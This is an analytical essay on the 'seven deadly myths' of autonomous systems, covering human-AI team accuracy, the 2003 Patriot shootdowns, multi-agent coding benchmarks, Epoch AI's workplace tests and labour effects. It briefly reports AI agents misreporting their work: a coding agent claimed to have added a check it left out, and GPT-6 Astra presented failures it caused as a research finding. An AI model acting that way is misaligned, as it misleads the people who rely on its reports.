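"The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems" first points out that human experts had crucial roles in nearly all of the most challenging uses of autonomy up to 2013. These included military drones, NASA's rovers, underwater vehicles and robots that inspect disaster sites. Someone who believes the myth that highly capable machines need no human collaborators could accept this, because no machine of the time was good enough to do those jobs without experts.

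Bradshaw and colleagues reply that joint work was, "or should have been", an intrinsic part of planning and running the missions, and that the experts were not there merely to make up for the machines' current limitations. The argument depends on this premise more than any other, but it is the least supported. The paper describes no mission in which people did something that a better machine could not have done, and the words "or should have been" turn a report into a recommendation. The Mars rovers support the premise only in part. According to the essay, NASA's engineers micromanaged the early rovers because they did not fully trust them. Perseverance now does most of its own steering, but people still choose where it goes because the mission exists to answer their questions.

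A comparison with human colleagues better supports the claim that highly capable machines still need collaborators. Bradshaw and colleagues ask what could be more troublesome to a group doing complex, fast-changing work than a colleague who performs perfectly well alone but cannot coordinate with the others. An example would be a surgeon who operates superbly but never tells the anesthetist what is coming next. The comparison assumes that the colleague is competent, so it would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes. However, it applies only where there is a group, and if the machine can do the whole job, a manager can also solve the coordination problem by removing everyone else.

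The last premise, stated under the sixth myth, is a prediction that "for the foreseeable future" even the brightest machines will be limited in the generality, if not the depth, of their reasoning, adaptability, social skills and senses. People are fallible, but they have many ways of reasoning and are sensitive to context, which helps the whole work system adapt to the unexpected. The prediction is empirical but has no date and no measure of generality. It is also independent of the comparison with the colleague, because machines could become as adaptable as people and still coordinate badly, or coordinate well within a narrow specialty.

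### NASA's Remote Agent

The essay's example of a design with no person in the loop is the Remote Agent, software that NASA developed in the 1990s to direct unmanned spacecraft on distant missions. Nobody on Earth would approve or correct the software's actions as it took them. NASA tested it in flight on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999.

NASA's engineers wanted spacecraft to act on their own because of the communication delay. A radio signal takes more than half an hour to travel between Earth and Jupiter. If a valve failed on a spacecraft there, a fix from controllers would arrive more than an hour later. The spacecraft might also miss a brief scientific opportunity while it waited for instructions.

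The communication delay is a reason for autonomy whether or not software makes better decisions than people. An expert could be far better than the Remote Agent at diagnosing a faulty valve and still be too far away to help. People also decide where a spacecraft goes, what instruments it carries and what its data mean, so they remain part of the mission even when software performs a task without them. Bradshaw and colleagues complain that later researchers kept treating full autonomy as a "holy grail" where there was no such delay, often in the hope of saving on salaries. They do not criticize the Remote Agent's design.

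### Two tests for a team

Whether a machine should have a human partner depends partly on the alternative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, in which the team does better than the person would alone, from human-AI synergy, in which it does better than either the person or the machine would alone. Augmentation is enough for a hospital that must by law leave decisions to a doctor, but an organization that is free to choose needs synergy, because otherwise the person or the machine would do at least as well alone.

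A simple model shows why synergy becomes harder as machines improve. Suppose a machine answers correctly with probability a, and a person checks every answer. The checker corrects a share c of the machine's errors but also spoils a share f of its right answers. Then:

Team accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the right answers that survive the check, and the second is the errors that the checker repairs. The checker improves on the machine only if this total is greater than a:

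a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c > a

(1 − a)c > af

f < c(1 − a)/a

The break-even value of f is therefore c(1 − a)/a. The table shows the results as the machine improves and the checker stays the same, correcting half of all errors and spoiling one right answer in twenty (c = 0.5, f = 0.05).

| Machine alone | Machine with this checker | Break-even value of f |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | 21.4% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
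| 99% | 94.55% | 0.51% |
| 99.9% | 94.96% | 0.05% |

The checker greatly improves the accuracy of the weakest machine but lowers that of the two strongest, although its own skill is the same in each case. A more accurate machine gives the checker more right answers to spoil and fewer errors to correct. This checker is ten times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, so it stops being useful once the machine gives more than ten right answers for every error, or is right about 91 percent of the time.

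The formula counts all mistakes equally, but mistakes often differ in severity. With the 99 percent machine, the checker introduces 9.9 errors for every one removed, which could still be worthwhile if the machine's errors kill patients and the checker's only cause delays. A more cautious checker, who overrules the machine only when certain, has an f close to zero and will hardly ever make the team worse. The model also covers only people who review finished answers, not people who tell the machine something it could not have known, which is closer to the teamwork that Bradshaw and colleagues recommend.

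### Experiments that combine people and AI

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

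| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, the human-AI teams did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two partners alone. They outperformed the better partner when that was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

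One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same interface and pool of participants for two tasks. The AI was 73 percent accurate both at classifying pictures of birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. People alone were 81 percent accurate with the birds, and people working with the AI reached 90 percent. With the reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate, and people working with the AI reached 69 percent, which was worse than the AI alone. These scores imply that participants must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes about birds and changed at least 5 percent of its right answers about reviews to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

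If this pattern holds, people will become less useful as checkers on each task where machines overtake them, which weakens the argument that human involvement improves accuracy. Explanations may not solve the problem, because experiments in which the AI provided explanations or confidence levels did not have significantly better results. Woods and his colleagues want machines to be observable, but they mostly mean while the machine is working, and an explanation attached to a finished answer is a weak substitute for that.

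The meta-analysis is a limited test of the fifth myth. It includes only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, which leaves out work that requires both. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the experiments mostly tested people checking an AI's work. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether this works better. Comparing a team with whichever partner scored higher also makes the team look slightly worse than it is, because the higher score may be partly luck.

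Teams did worse than the better partner alone when people had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks rests on 34 comparisons and could be chance. Much of the work people now give language models involves creating something, so the negative average may not apply to it. The experiments also predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

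### Agents that work well alone and badly together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents coordinate poorly when programming together. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same software. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to change some of the same code. Each agent works on its own copy and cannot see the other's, though both can send messages at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features. For comparison, they also had a single agent add both features.

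Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 percent of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent doing all the work. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30 percent with four.

The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to send messages. The messages reduced clashing edits, but these pairs succeeded no more often than pairs the researchers had barred from messaging. In one case, two agents carefully divided up the lines of code, so their edits did not clash, but the program still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use.

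Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42 percent, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if the planned work would not exist. In 32 percent, an agent broke a promise or made one that its partner could not verify. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had finished, but had left the check out. The remaining 26 percent were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered.

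This is good evidence that working alone and working with others are separate abilities, which the comparison with the troublesome colleague depends on. It is much weaker evidence that machines need people, because a manager who read these results would give both features to one agent. Khatua and colleagues did not try the tasks on pairs of human programmers, who can normally look at each other's code, so the benchmark does not measure how far agents fall short of people. They suspect that agents need the same abilities to cooperate with humans, but they did not test that. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

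*Collaborative Gym* (2024) paired an agent built on GPT-4o with people who needed to plan a trip, analyze a table of data or write a survey of research. In one comparison, participants first took turns with the agent, then did a comparable task in which either side could act at any time. They rated the result and their satisfaction after each session. The comparison tests Bradshaw and colleagues' idea that close teamwork is continuous rather than a series of handoffs. It does not test whether the person was necessary, because a person took part in both sessions. Everyone also did the sessions in the same order, so practice could have favored the second.

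### Mathematics with little human help

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems with very little human help. OpenAI released an AI proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Anthropic posted a computer-checkable proof, credited to a Claude model, that VP ≠ VNP. Linford (2026), in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*, describes the problem as algebra's cousin of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Google's AI wrote a proof about factoring whole numbers after a single human prompt, and Google published it, as Linford (2026) reports in *Google's AI writes a math proof as encryption rumors spread*.

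A single prompt is very little collaboration by the standards of 2013, but people contributed more than the prompt. They had posed the problems and developed the mathematics that the machines drew on. OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof relied on earlier human work that OpenAI had not properly credited, according to the outside experts who reviewed it in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). These contributions came before the machines started, though. Human mathematicians also build on other people's work, and we still credit them with proving theorems alone.

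People also contributed less to the checking than they once would have. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the written proof ran to 1,147 pages, and that OpenAI had not yet released it when its appointed physicists affirmed the computer-checked version. That version is in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every logical step. Such a checker has an f of almost zero in the formula, unlike a tired person 900 pages into a proof, so it remains useful however good the machine becomes.

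Lean would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, so experts still have to confirm that the definitions express what physicists intended. This is a much smaller job than finding the proof, and it concerns the goal more than the reasoning. For problems like these, with an exact goal and a mechanical check, the belief that highly capable machines don't need human collaborators, which Bradshaw and colleagues call a myth, is close to the truth.

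### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Employers can rarely specify a task as precisely as a theorem, so Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

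The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The models were best at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

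In November, Epoch published results for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had just reported a record score of 174 for Fable on that index in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to make a model the only judge of its own output.

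The test covers a few tasks from one organization, whose own staff set the standard. The models got only one attempt, whereas employees normally revise their drafts after a colleague comments. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures. The results show that in November 2026 people at Epoch still had to supply skills the models lacked, except in one small part of the job.

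The 2013 forecast that machine reasoning would stay narrow was wrong, unless its "foreseeable future" was shorter than 13 years. A single model can now analyze data, design a graphic and plan an experiment, though not to a professional standard, and no machine could do that in 2013. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning a general intelligence with uneven abilities. The forecast has so far been right about how machines compare with people. The models at Epoch still have weaknesses, such as missing what matters in a result, in areas close to the human strengths that Bradshaw and colleagues listed.

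### Competence, goals and coordination

"Machines need people" can mean that machines need human competence, someone to state the goal, or coordination with the people around them. The need for competence depends on the task and the machine, and it can end, as it did for most of Epoch's basic charts. Where a machine is already more accurate than the people checking it, their help may do harm. An argument for human involvement that rests only on machines' mistakes will therefore weaken as machines improve.

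Someone has to state the goal even for a machine that makes no mistakes. This work is often missing from tests of AI models because people finish it before the test starts. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes how Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tested three models on 322 jobs that people had already completed for paying clients. Upwork used only jobs with a clearly defined scope, and expert freelancers first wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each. One prompt may be enough for a well-known theorem, but a client with an open-ended job may not know the criteria until the first draft turns out to be wrong, and then the client and the machine have to work out the goal together.

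A machine has to coordinate because other people are involved in the work, and an excellent machine can need to do so just as much as a less capable one. An employer can sometimes remove this need by giving the machine the whole job, as with the programming agents that did better alone, but not when people have to be there anyway. A rescue robot might search its half of a collapsed building without error, but if it doesn't tell the firefighters which rooms it has cleared, they will have to search those rooms again.

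## Whether machines replace human work or change it

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a machine changes the task it helps with. The sixth myth on their list is that machines, once they have enough autonomy, simply substitute for people or multiply what people can do. A security manager who believes this expects a patrol robot to do one guard's rounds and leave everyone else's job as it was, or expects one guard with ten robots to cover ten times as much ground. But the guard with ten robots has a new job, which is to set their routes, watch ten screens and decide which alarms to believe.

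Researchers use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The essay's simplest counterexample is a writer who swaps a pencil for a computer. The writer works faster in some respects, but a power cut stops the work, and typing and formatting take different skills from handwriting. Most writers are still better off with the computer, so a change in the work isn't necessarily a reason to avoid the machine. The harder question is whether the new work is large or dangerous enough to outweigh the machine's benefits.

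### Function allocation

Function allocation divides a system's tasks between people and machines according to which does each one better. The method grew out of research during and just after the Second World War, and the psychologist Paul Fitts published its best-known list of human and machine strengths in 1951. An engineer gives people the tasks that need sophisticated judgment and machines the tasks that need extremely precise movement, then decides how to handle those that either could do. Later versions let software assign these tasks from moment to moment, depending on which was free.

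Bradshaw and colleagues think the method fails because the tasks are not separate. Suppose a hospital buys monitors that take patients' blood pressure every hour, more consistently than nurses do. When nurses took the readings, they also noticed whether the patient was confused or in pain, but nobody had listed that as a task. Now the doctor depends on the monitor's alarm, the monitor depends on someone to fit the cuff properly, and the nurses have to work out which alarms are false.

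Someone also has to make sure that the machine is working. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* treats this supervision as unavoidable when work moves from a person to a machine, and offers engineers a template for including it in their models. A thermostat is an exception, since most households ignore theirs for months. The template is still useful, because an engineer who deletes the human task from a model without adding supervision will overestimate how much work the machine saves.

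A defender of function allocation could accept all this and add supervision to the list of tasks. That would repair part of the method, but the engineer would still have to know every new task in advance, and some appear only after people start using the machine. The hospital, for example, might learn what the nurse's visits were worth only after they had stopped.

### Eight promises and what users found

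The table that the essay took from Sarter, Woods and Billings compares eight promised benefits of automation with what users experienced. Its evidence comes mainly from airliner cockpits, so the examples here also come from flying.

| Subject | Promise | Complication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | The machine does a person's task, and performance improves | People's roles and habits change | A pilot stops steering and manages a flight computer |
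| Workload | People have less to do | New mental work, often at the wrong time | A late change of runway makes the crew reprogram the computer while descending |
| Attention | People can concentrate on the right answer | More things to keep track of | A pilot has to notice when the autopilot changes its own settings |
| Knowledge | People need to know less | People need new skills and may lose the context for decisions | A pilot has to learn how the autopilot behaves as well as how to fly |
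| Teamwork | The machine works on its own | It has to coordinate with people | An autopilot hands back a plane that is already hard to control |
| Teamwork | People need the same feedback as before | They need new kinds of feedback | A pilot who isn't holding the controls needs a display to reveal that ice is affecting the wings |
| Complexity | The system is more flexible | Extra features and modes create new errors | A pilot enters a descent angle, and the computer reads it as a rate of descent |
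| Complexity | People make fewer errors | People and machines misunderstand each other | The crew expects the plane to level off, but the autopilot has no such instruction |

The workload rows concern when automation makes work harder. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle": as trouble grows, people have to do more monitoring, deciding and communicating. Anything awkward about using the computer therefore causes the most difficulty when the crew is already busy. An autopilot could reduce a crew's average workload over a ten-hour flight and still increase it during the ten minutes when a mistake is most likely.

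Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that new cockpits gave pilots more to learn. Some airlines taught only "basic" modes and left pilots to learn the others on the job, and airlines disagreed about which modes were basic. The researchers paraphrased one manager as saying that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off." *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that supervision takes skill because people who couldn't do the job themselves wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over.

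The entry on flexibility also has good support. Woods and Sarter define a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode of a device but is wrong in its current mode. Such an error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. A hand-flown plane with a single set of controls gives pilots far fewer chances to make this error.

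All eight entries in the essay's table describe drawbacks. The table leaves out the economic and safety benefits of cockpit automation, which Woods and Sarter acknowledge at the start of their own report. It also gives no measurements, so it is a good checklist for someone buying a machine but doesn't show whether the machine is worth having.

### The law of stretched systems

One entry in the table refers to a general law that explains why workloads don't fall. The essay quotes Woods and Hollnagel's statement of the law, "every system is stretched to operate at its capacity." When a new technology improves a system, people use the improvement to work more intensely and at a faster pace. *Going Solid* (2005), a paper on patient safety, credits the law to Hirschhorn and applies it to hospitals, which routinely operate at the limit of their capacity.

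Suppose a new scanner cuts the time per patient from 30 minutes to 15. The hospital can now scan 32 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 16. If it has a waiting list, it probably will, and the radiologist will have twice as many scans to read. The technician will be as busy as before. Patients benefit, which may be what the hospital wanted, but a manager who bought the scanner to reduce the staff's work will be disappointed.

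Woods and Sarter noticed the same thing in pilot training. When airlines found a better way to train pilots, economic pressure led them to shorten the training rather than raise the standard.

This law is too broad as a statement about "every system", because it holds only where there is unmet demand. A parking garage that installs a ticket machine has no more spaces to sell, so the owner is likely to just employ fewer attendants. The law is also hard to refute if any increase in pace counts as confirmation. A testable version would predict that when a tool shortens a task, output rises enough to keep each person's hours about the same. That could be true of the people who still have jobs even if there are fewer of them.

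### The Patriot missile batteries

The best-documented military case is the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft, killing three people. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and a co-author of *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, took part in the laboratory's investigation. He had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

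A Patriot battery can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot worked much lower, in airspace full of friendly planes. When the Army first deployed it in 1984, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

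The 1991 Gulf War changed this. Patriot crews had to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception, so they switched to automatic. The Army was impressed, and then reduced both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* paraphrases an officer's explanation: "We thought that automation did not require well-trained crews." *The Seven Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems* had accused sponsors of thinking this way without citing one who did, so the remark is useful evidence that somebody held the belief and acted on it.

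#### The two shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Patriot crew electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no answer. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

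The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that didn't show in the cockpit. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighboring battery and limited information about other aircraft in the area. If the battery's crew had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

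It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had under ten seconds. They might have been able to ask the neighboring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the computer's answer.

After this loss, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a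 US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

The F/A-18 case is a mode error almost exactly as Woods and Sarter define it. "Ready" would have been a harmless order in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it was an order to shoot. The second look that commanders had added after the Tornado contributed to the problem by giving the launchers another setting for people to track.

#### What the Army expected of the crews

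Automation had changed the crews' job from operating a weapon to supervising one. They had to monitor the computer for long periods and overrule it in the rare cases when it was wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the laboratory's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

The Army had not prepared crews for this job. Tests since the 1980s had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the Army hadn't added this to crews' training or procedures. It taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army tended to fill key positions with its newest people and move them on before they became experts. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted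 that after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills control officers needed to keep track of everything in the air had atrophied.

This history supports several entries in the table. The crews needed more knowledge and had more to keep track of. They needed information they had never required when they aimed the weapon themselves, such as how often the computer was wrong. The law of stretched systems also applies, since the Army bought Patriot to shoot down aircraft and then gave the batteries missile defense as well once automation made it possible.

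Hawley adds that nobody worked out during design which tasks would be left for the operators, or whether a person could do them. Bradshaw and colleagues expect function allocation to lead to this failure, though here the engineers seem to have skipped the method more than misapplied it.

#### How far automation was to blame

The evidence is not independent of the theory, because Hawley co-wrote the 2014 article and the 2013 essay cites his work. But he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. A warrant officer who had helped investigate them told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened". That makes his account better support for the theory than an explanation made only afterward.

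Some of the causes had little to do with changes in human work. The Tornado's faulty equipment would have endangered it under any crew, and tighter criteria might have prevented the misclassification without any change in training. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the Tornado's loss, but other systems might have prevented it if they hadn't failed.

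The automation also did what the Army wanted it to do, which no crew could have done by hand. A separate Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused any damage. The task force called this "a substantial success".

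Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the batteries shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Even when errors are this rare, they will make up a large share of engagements if there are more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it recommended more operator control.

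The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's consent before the system fires. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls it a step back from fully automated operation. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that it was still not much longer and that similar mistakes recurred when tests departed from the script. He accepts automation and thinks an attack by many missiles at once would require it. But he warns that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

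### Programmers and office workers

Pilots and missile crews supervise machines that act in seconds. Office workers now face similar questions about AI tools, but they have more time to check the results.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, but it made them 19 percent slower. Afterward, they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

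Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing what the AI had produced. The tool took over some of the typing but created enough other work to cancel the saving, an effect the substitution myth overlooks. The programmers' mistaken impression also suggests that an organization can't rely on a tool's users to tell it whether the tool saves time.

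The result applied to expert programmers using the tools of early 2025 on familiar code, and it didn't last. METR began a larger experiment later that year and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Both are probably too low, because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. METR concluded that the experiment needed a different design.

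The two experiments show that the new work can outweigh the savings with one generation of tools and not with the next. Both results are consistent with Bradshaw and colleagues' claim that the task changes, but the later one counts against any claim that the change usually cancels the benefit.

In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) tested something closer to the law of stretched systems. They spent eight months studying a US technology company with about 200 employees. People who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. Product managers and designers began writing code, for instance, which engineers then had to review and correct. A study of designers alone would have missed this extra work for engineers.

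The law predicts this result, but the evidence comes from one company, with no comparison group that went without AI. Technology firms also tend to have more ideas than time, so spare capacity is more likely to turn into extra work there than elsewhere. An office that processes a fixed number of insurance claims might respond differently.

### Paid projects that an AI can do alone

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures replacement more directly. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, about twice the score of the next best models it listed.

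A score of 41.3 percent doesn't mean that a client needs 41.3 percent less human work, because somebody has to find out which results are good. Let p be the share of good results and c the time it takes to inspect one, as a fraction of the time a person would need for the whole project. If a person redoes every rejected project from scratch, the human work per project is:

Human work = c + (1 − p)

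The first term is the inspection and the second is the projects that a person still has to do. The agent saves work only if the total is less than 1, that is, if p is greater than c. Suppose inspection takes a tenth as long as doing the work. With p at 2.5 percent, the total is 1.075, so using the agent would have added 7.5 percent to the work. With p at 41.3 percent, the total is 0.687, a saving of nearly a third.

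Both sides of the debate can therefore be right about the same technology a year apart. In October 2025 supervision cost more than it saved, as critics of substitution would expect. By November 2026 it cost much less, though it hadn't disappeared. The formula optimistically assumes that the inspector catches every bad result, and pessimistically that a rejected result is worthless.

Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand to a machine. The client writes a brief and receives a file, whether a person or an agent does the work. A Patriot crew or a nurse, by contrast, shares information with colleagues all day. The more a job involves contact with other people's work, the further the substitution myth is likely to be from the truth.

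### Employment

If AI replaces people on a large scale, it should eventually affect hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they see a problem for one group rather than a general loss of jobs.

Results from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), so a general slowdown is a plausible explanation there. None of these studies assigned AI to employers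 at random, so each result could reflect something else that happened in the same years.

If young workers are the ones losing out, the Patriot case suggests that employers could suffer later. Beginners' routine tasks are often the easiest to automate, but beginners become experts by doing them. *Myths of Automation, Part 2* warns that an organization that depletes its expertise can take a long time to replace it. An accounting firm that stops hiring juniors may save money for several years before it runs short of people who can tell when the software is wrong.

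### Can a job change and disappear?

Automation can change a job for the people who keep it and also reduce the number of people the employer needs. Critics of the substitution myth sometimes write as if changing the work ruled out cutting jobs. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, count it as a myth that automation reduces the need for staff, and argue that operators have new things to do instead of fewer. Airliners went through both changes at once. Older jets carried two pilots and a flight engineer, while the automated cockpits that Woods and Sarter studied gave the pilots new work and generally had no engineer.

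The number of people an employer needs depends on three quantities:

People = (output × human hours per unit of output) / hours each person works

A hypothetical design firm has 100 employees. AI cuts the human hours per design by 40 percent, including the time spent checking, and lower prices bring in 20 percent more orders. The firm now needs 100 × 1.2 × 0.6 = 72 people. Those who stay have different tasks and are just as busy, as the substitution myth's critics and the law of stretched systems both predict, but the other 28 lose their jobs. Orders would have to rise by two-thirds for the firm to keep everyone.

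Bradshaw and colleagues are more careful than the 2018 article, since they leave room for cases like this. Hoffman made a similar concession in a talk the same year. According to Clements in *'The reality of technology never matches the promise'*, he argued that automation does not replace entire jobs and creates new ones, though some may be lost. The flight engineers are a counterexample to the claim that it does not replace entire jobs. The 2013 version is better because it recognizes that replacement happens but is rarely simple. A planner who counts only the tasks removed will get the number of people needed wrong.

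The word "simple" could make even this version impossible to refute. Automatic elevators replaced elevator operators and left passengers with a button to press, which is close to a pure substitution. A critic could still cite the emergency telephone and the maintenance contract as evidence that the work changed. If any change counts as transformation, no evidence could show that a machine was a simple substitute.

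A fair test would set a threshold in advance. Researchers could pick workplaces that hand an activity to a machine and record how the remaining people spend their hours, what training they need, and what kinds of mistakes occur before and after the change. If those records hardly changed, especially in closely connected work such as air defense or nursing, that would count against Bradshaw and colleagues. For freelance projects, researchers could time how long clients spend writing briefs, inspecting files and asking for corrections before and after they switch from people to agents. If those hours stayed the same and the files were as good, the agent would be a simple substitute for the person from the client's point of view.

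## Whether full autonomy should be the goal

The seventh myth is that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues spend only two short paragraphs on it, and rely mostly on what they have already said. Their argument has four steps:

1. No machine is competent in every task and situation, so full autonomy in the usual, simplistic sense is "barely possible".
2. Adding automation has costs, which their table of complications lists.
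3. In some cases, those costs are greater than the benefits.
4. Full autonomy is therefore not always desirable.

They never state the third step, but the argument needs it, because something can have costs and still be worth having every time.

The essay concludes only that full autonomy is not always the right goal. One job that people should keep is enough to make this true, and Shneiderman's example of a pianist who wants no automation at all provides one. An engineer could agree and still think that full autonomy is the right goal for most work. The essay's tone suggests that full autonomy is usually a mistake, but the essay doesn't argue for that.

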